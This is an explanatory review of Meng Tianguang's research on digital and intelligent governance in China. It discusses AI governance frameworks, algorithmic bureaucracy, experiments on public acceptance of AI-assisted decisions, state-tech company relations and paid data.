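In *Technology Embedding and System Absorption*, Shen Feiwei, a public administration scholar in Hangzhou, criticises research that pairs the empowering effects of technology with its use for supervision. He thinks this research concentrates on the structure of governance and neglects the underlying institutions, and that Chinese governments have mostly upgraded their technical tools without enough institutional support. His criticism is of a whole line of research, and it applies better to Meng's two-part distinction than to Meng's digital government index, which scores institutions separately.

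In 2022, Meng proposed a model of digital government as a "digital governance ecosystem" (数字治理生态). The metaphor suits China in that governments there rely heavily on private platforms to reach residents. It is less apt in that the Chinese state makes rules for the other participants, which no member of a natural ecosystem does.

Yu and Zhou (2023), in *Beyond Technology Empowerment*, sort research on digital governance into three approaches, focused on how technology strengthens those who govern, how it changes bureaucratic organisations, and how the whole system of public governance is changing. They find all three reasonable but think that keeping them separate limits what the theory can explain, so they propose joining them by studying digital reform as a process. Meng's articles touch on all three approaches. The 2021 distinction is about empowerment, the 2022 model is about the wider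 system, and a 2026 article is about bureaucracy.

### Intelligent governance

Meng used the term "intelligent governance" (智能治理) for both an article and a textbook in 2023. The article covers the questions that general AI raises for governance. Tsinghua University's political science department posted it in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The textbook presents AI as a way to modernise government.

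Meng has also written about the need for governments to govern AI itself. In *The Development Approaches of Artificial Intelligence Governance at Home and Abroad*, Zhao Juan, Chang Duofen and Meng argue that AI strongly supports changes in how people produce, live and govern, but that its spread also brings risks that urgently need managing. They write that the age of "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能) is arriving. The Chinese term is also the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but here it probably means general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

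Their TOPE framework covers technology, organisation, policy and ethics. They used it to compare policy documents from the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. They concluded that governments should coordinate their work on all four, because each affects the others, and that countries should jointly build a connected global system for governing AI.

The argument for coordination is sound. A rule against biased decisions achieves little unless an office has to enforce it and has technical staff who can test a model for bias. But policy documents show what governments have promised, so a comparison based on them can miss large differences in enforcement. The framework also has no separate heading for courts or the press, which can expose a government's own misuse of AI.

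### Algorithms inside the bureaucracy

Meng and Wu Peilin (2024) wrote about "algorithmic politics" (算法政治), meaning how algorithms become part of governing and their political effects. Even a routine administrative algorithm can have such effects. For example, if a program that assigned complaints from Beijing's 12345 hotline kept sending difficult cases to subdistricts without the power to solve them, those offices would look lazy and the real cause would be hidden.

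Official policy encourages this use of AI, within limits. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list sorting and assigning calls and work orders among suitable tasks, along with answering questions, drafting documents and assisting law enforcement. Under the guidelines, AI has a "supportive" role, and departments should guard against "hallucinations", or false output, with measures such as human review.

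Tang Meng and Meng Tianguang (2026) examined how the digital revolution affects government organisation in an article on "digital bureaucracy" (数字科层制). They had earlier written about how the lowest levels of government carry out routine tasks. A traditional bureaucracy runs on fixed offices, ranks, written rules and files, and digital systems could plausibly loosen or tighten this structure. Shared data can let two departments solve a problem without asking a common superior, but it can also let that superior check every step a junior official takes.

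In *数字化治理* ("Digital governance"), Fudan University professor Chen Mingming (2023) is more worried about tighter control. He warns that digital supervision can leave people less room to use their judgement and reduce trust in them. He adds that some departments care more about appearances than results. He finds such problems unsurprising in an unfinished reform, and attributes them partly to the technology and partly to people, including the reformers' intentions and ambitions. He doesn't object to governing with numbers, and recalls the historian Ray Huang's argument that imperial China was weak partly because it couldn't do so.

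Meng's findings on ambitious subdistrict secretaries in Beijing support the point that offices can look responsive without being so. An AI system trained to close cases quickly could make this problem worse, because it would learn from the offices that were best at looking responsive.

Citizens face risks too. *Automating Governance in China*, a book on automated decision-making, discusses discontent with "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through their data. In Meng's terms, such technology strengthens the state without giving citizens matching power.

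### Public acceptance of AI-assisted decisions

Zhang J., Cao J. and Meng (2026) used an experiment to study AI-assisted decisions and popular legitimacy in China. Popular legitimacy is the public's belief that a government has the right to rule and that people should accept its decisions. The article, "Digital Legitimation and Compensation" (*Journal of Chinese Political Science*), combines Meng's early interest in political trust with his later work on AI.

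Other experiments suggest that public acceptance of AI depends heavily on whether it assists officials or replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Overall, participants saw AI as less legitimate than human decision-makers. They were more accepting when it supported people, but consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone.

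Chinese participants also preferred human decision-makers in *From comparison to collaboration*, a study by Xiao and colleagues (2026). The researchers ran two experiments, with 611 and 894 participants. One used vignettes, or short descriptions of imaginary situations. The other was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a decision at once to learn which matter most. Participants found human decisions more acceptable even though they thought AI performed better in some respects, so a government can't assume that people will accept a system because it is more capable.

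The outcome of a decision also affects what people want from AI. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China. Accountability mattered most when an AI decision caused citizens a loss, while effectiveness mattered more when they gained. This makes sense for welfare benefits, where a person whose claim succeeds mostly wants the money to arrive on time, but a person whose claim fails wants to know who is responsible and how to appeal.

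It is unclear who should answer for such a decision, since an official, a software company and a data supplier may all have contributed to it. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied both the party that gives an account of a decision and the "account holder", usually the party entitled to demand and judge that account. Citizens saw people as more legitimate account holders than AI systems. An automated complaints system may therefore be a poor way to deal with mistakes in automated decisions.

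*Power in the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, challenges the idea that human involvement makes automated decisions more legitimate. Most of the evidence comes from democracies, where researchers often assume that a human adds accountability and moral judgement, but under authoritarian rule the human may mainly add power. The paper examines China's Health Code, the pandemic system that gave people a coloured code on their phones and restricted the movements of those with the wrong colour. It measures legitimacy by how willing people are to express discontent with a decision.

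That measure is hard to interpret, since people may keep quiet because they accept a decision or because they think objecting is useless or dangerous. Researchers who use questionnaires could get more honest answers with a list experiment like the one Meng used with Chinese leaders. They would still be measuring reactions to imaginary decisions, and people may feel differently when a system refuses their own application.

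### Elite and public views

Zhang J., Wang Y. and Meng (2026) compared how elites and ordinary people in China see digital governance. The comparison matters in practice because officials choose the systems that the public has to use. Officials also tend to see benefits such as less paperwork first, and may underestimate the trouble a new app causes elderly residents.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also describes a 2020 survey covering 142 countries that found a similar gap. About 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing workers and 35% of service workers. The figures are international, so the gap within China could be larger or smaller.

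*Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) made a more direct comparison in mainland China. It surveyed 214 civil servants and about as many citizens to learn how AI changes to the language of written exchanges between government and the public affected the quality of those exchanges. Showing both groups the same kind of reply can reveal whether officials misjudge what citizens want. But the participants came from a paid online survey platform, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

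### Local governments and technology companies

Song W., Zhang J. and Meng (2025) use the term "digital corporatism" in their study of how the Chinese state and businesses build the government's digital capacity. In political science, corporatism is an arrangement where the state gives selected organisations a recognised role in policy and expects cooperation in return. It differs from an open market, where any company can compete on equal terms, and from a command system, where the state just gives orders.

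Song and Meng (2026) followed this with an article in *The China Quarterly* on the emergence of "local digital platform vehicles". The name recalls China's local government financing vehicles, companies that local governments set up to borrow and invest. Those companies let local governments do things they couldn't easily do themselves, but also built up large debts that were hard to see from outside. Any company between a government and its digital systems raises similar questions about who controls it and who pays if it fails.

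Governments depend on technology companies for their engineers, computing power and users, which gives the companies some bargaining power even in an authoritarian state. Stockmann and Luo (2025), in *The Digital Dilemma*, describe the state's problem as wanting both enough openness for the digital economy to grow and more political control. Daniela Stockmann works at the Hertie School in Berlin and Ting Luo at the University of Birmingham.

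Stockmann and Luo call their model "popular corporatism". According to Sinica Podcast's *Governing Digital China*, an interview with Stockmann, it describes a three-way relationship in which big platform companies bargain with the state, and ordinary internet users' preferences help determine what both can do. Song, Zhang and Meng concentrate on the state and business. Their narrower focus suits software that a city buys for its own offices, because residents can't easily abandon it. The three-way model is better suited to social media, where dissatisfied users may leave a platform.

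The official guidelines may change which governments depend most on companies. Under them, county governments should in principle use the models and computing power of the level above instead of building their own. For common tasks such as answering questions, departments should use only market-tested products registered with the internet regulator. Sharing should save poor counties from buying systems they can't maintain, but it mostly moves the dependence on companies up to provinces and big cities. Meng now helps set standards for platform companies as a member of the national platform economy committee.

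### Paid data and the value of questions

In December 2025, Meng called for a system in which users pay for high-quality data. The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of China's data policy, published his commentary as an "expert interpretation", and Tsinghua University listed it on 11 December. Chinese agencies commonly use this format to have academics explain and support official policy, so such commentaries are unlikely to contain criticism of it. Meng had written on a closely related subject in 2022, when he and Yan Yu published an article on the types of data, who owns them and how to govern them.

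The general case for payment is that good data are expensive to collect, clean and label but cheap to copy. A hospital or factory that gets nothing for sharing its records has little reason to prepare them well, so AI developers get worse training data. Prices are hard to set, though, because buyers can't fully judge a dataset before seeing it, and afterward they may no longer need to pay. Charging for public data is also harder to justify because taxpayers have already paid to collect them, and many of the records are about people who never agreed to a sale.

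Meng's 2026 press appearances focused more on people than on data. In a *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* interview in May, he spoke about investing in people as a reliable source of growth in an uncertain future. In *Beijing Daily* in July, he argued that learning to ask questions becomes more valuable when answers are easy to get. This fits his promotion of AI as a research tool, since researchers who can get an analysis in minutes spend more of their time deciding what to analyse. Students still need to learn many facts, however, because people who know little about a subject struggle to ask good questions or notice when a chatbot is wrong.
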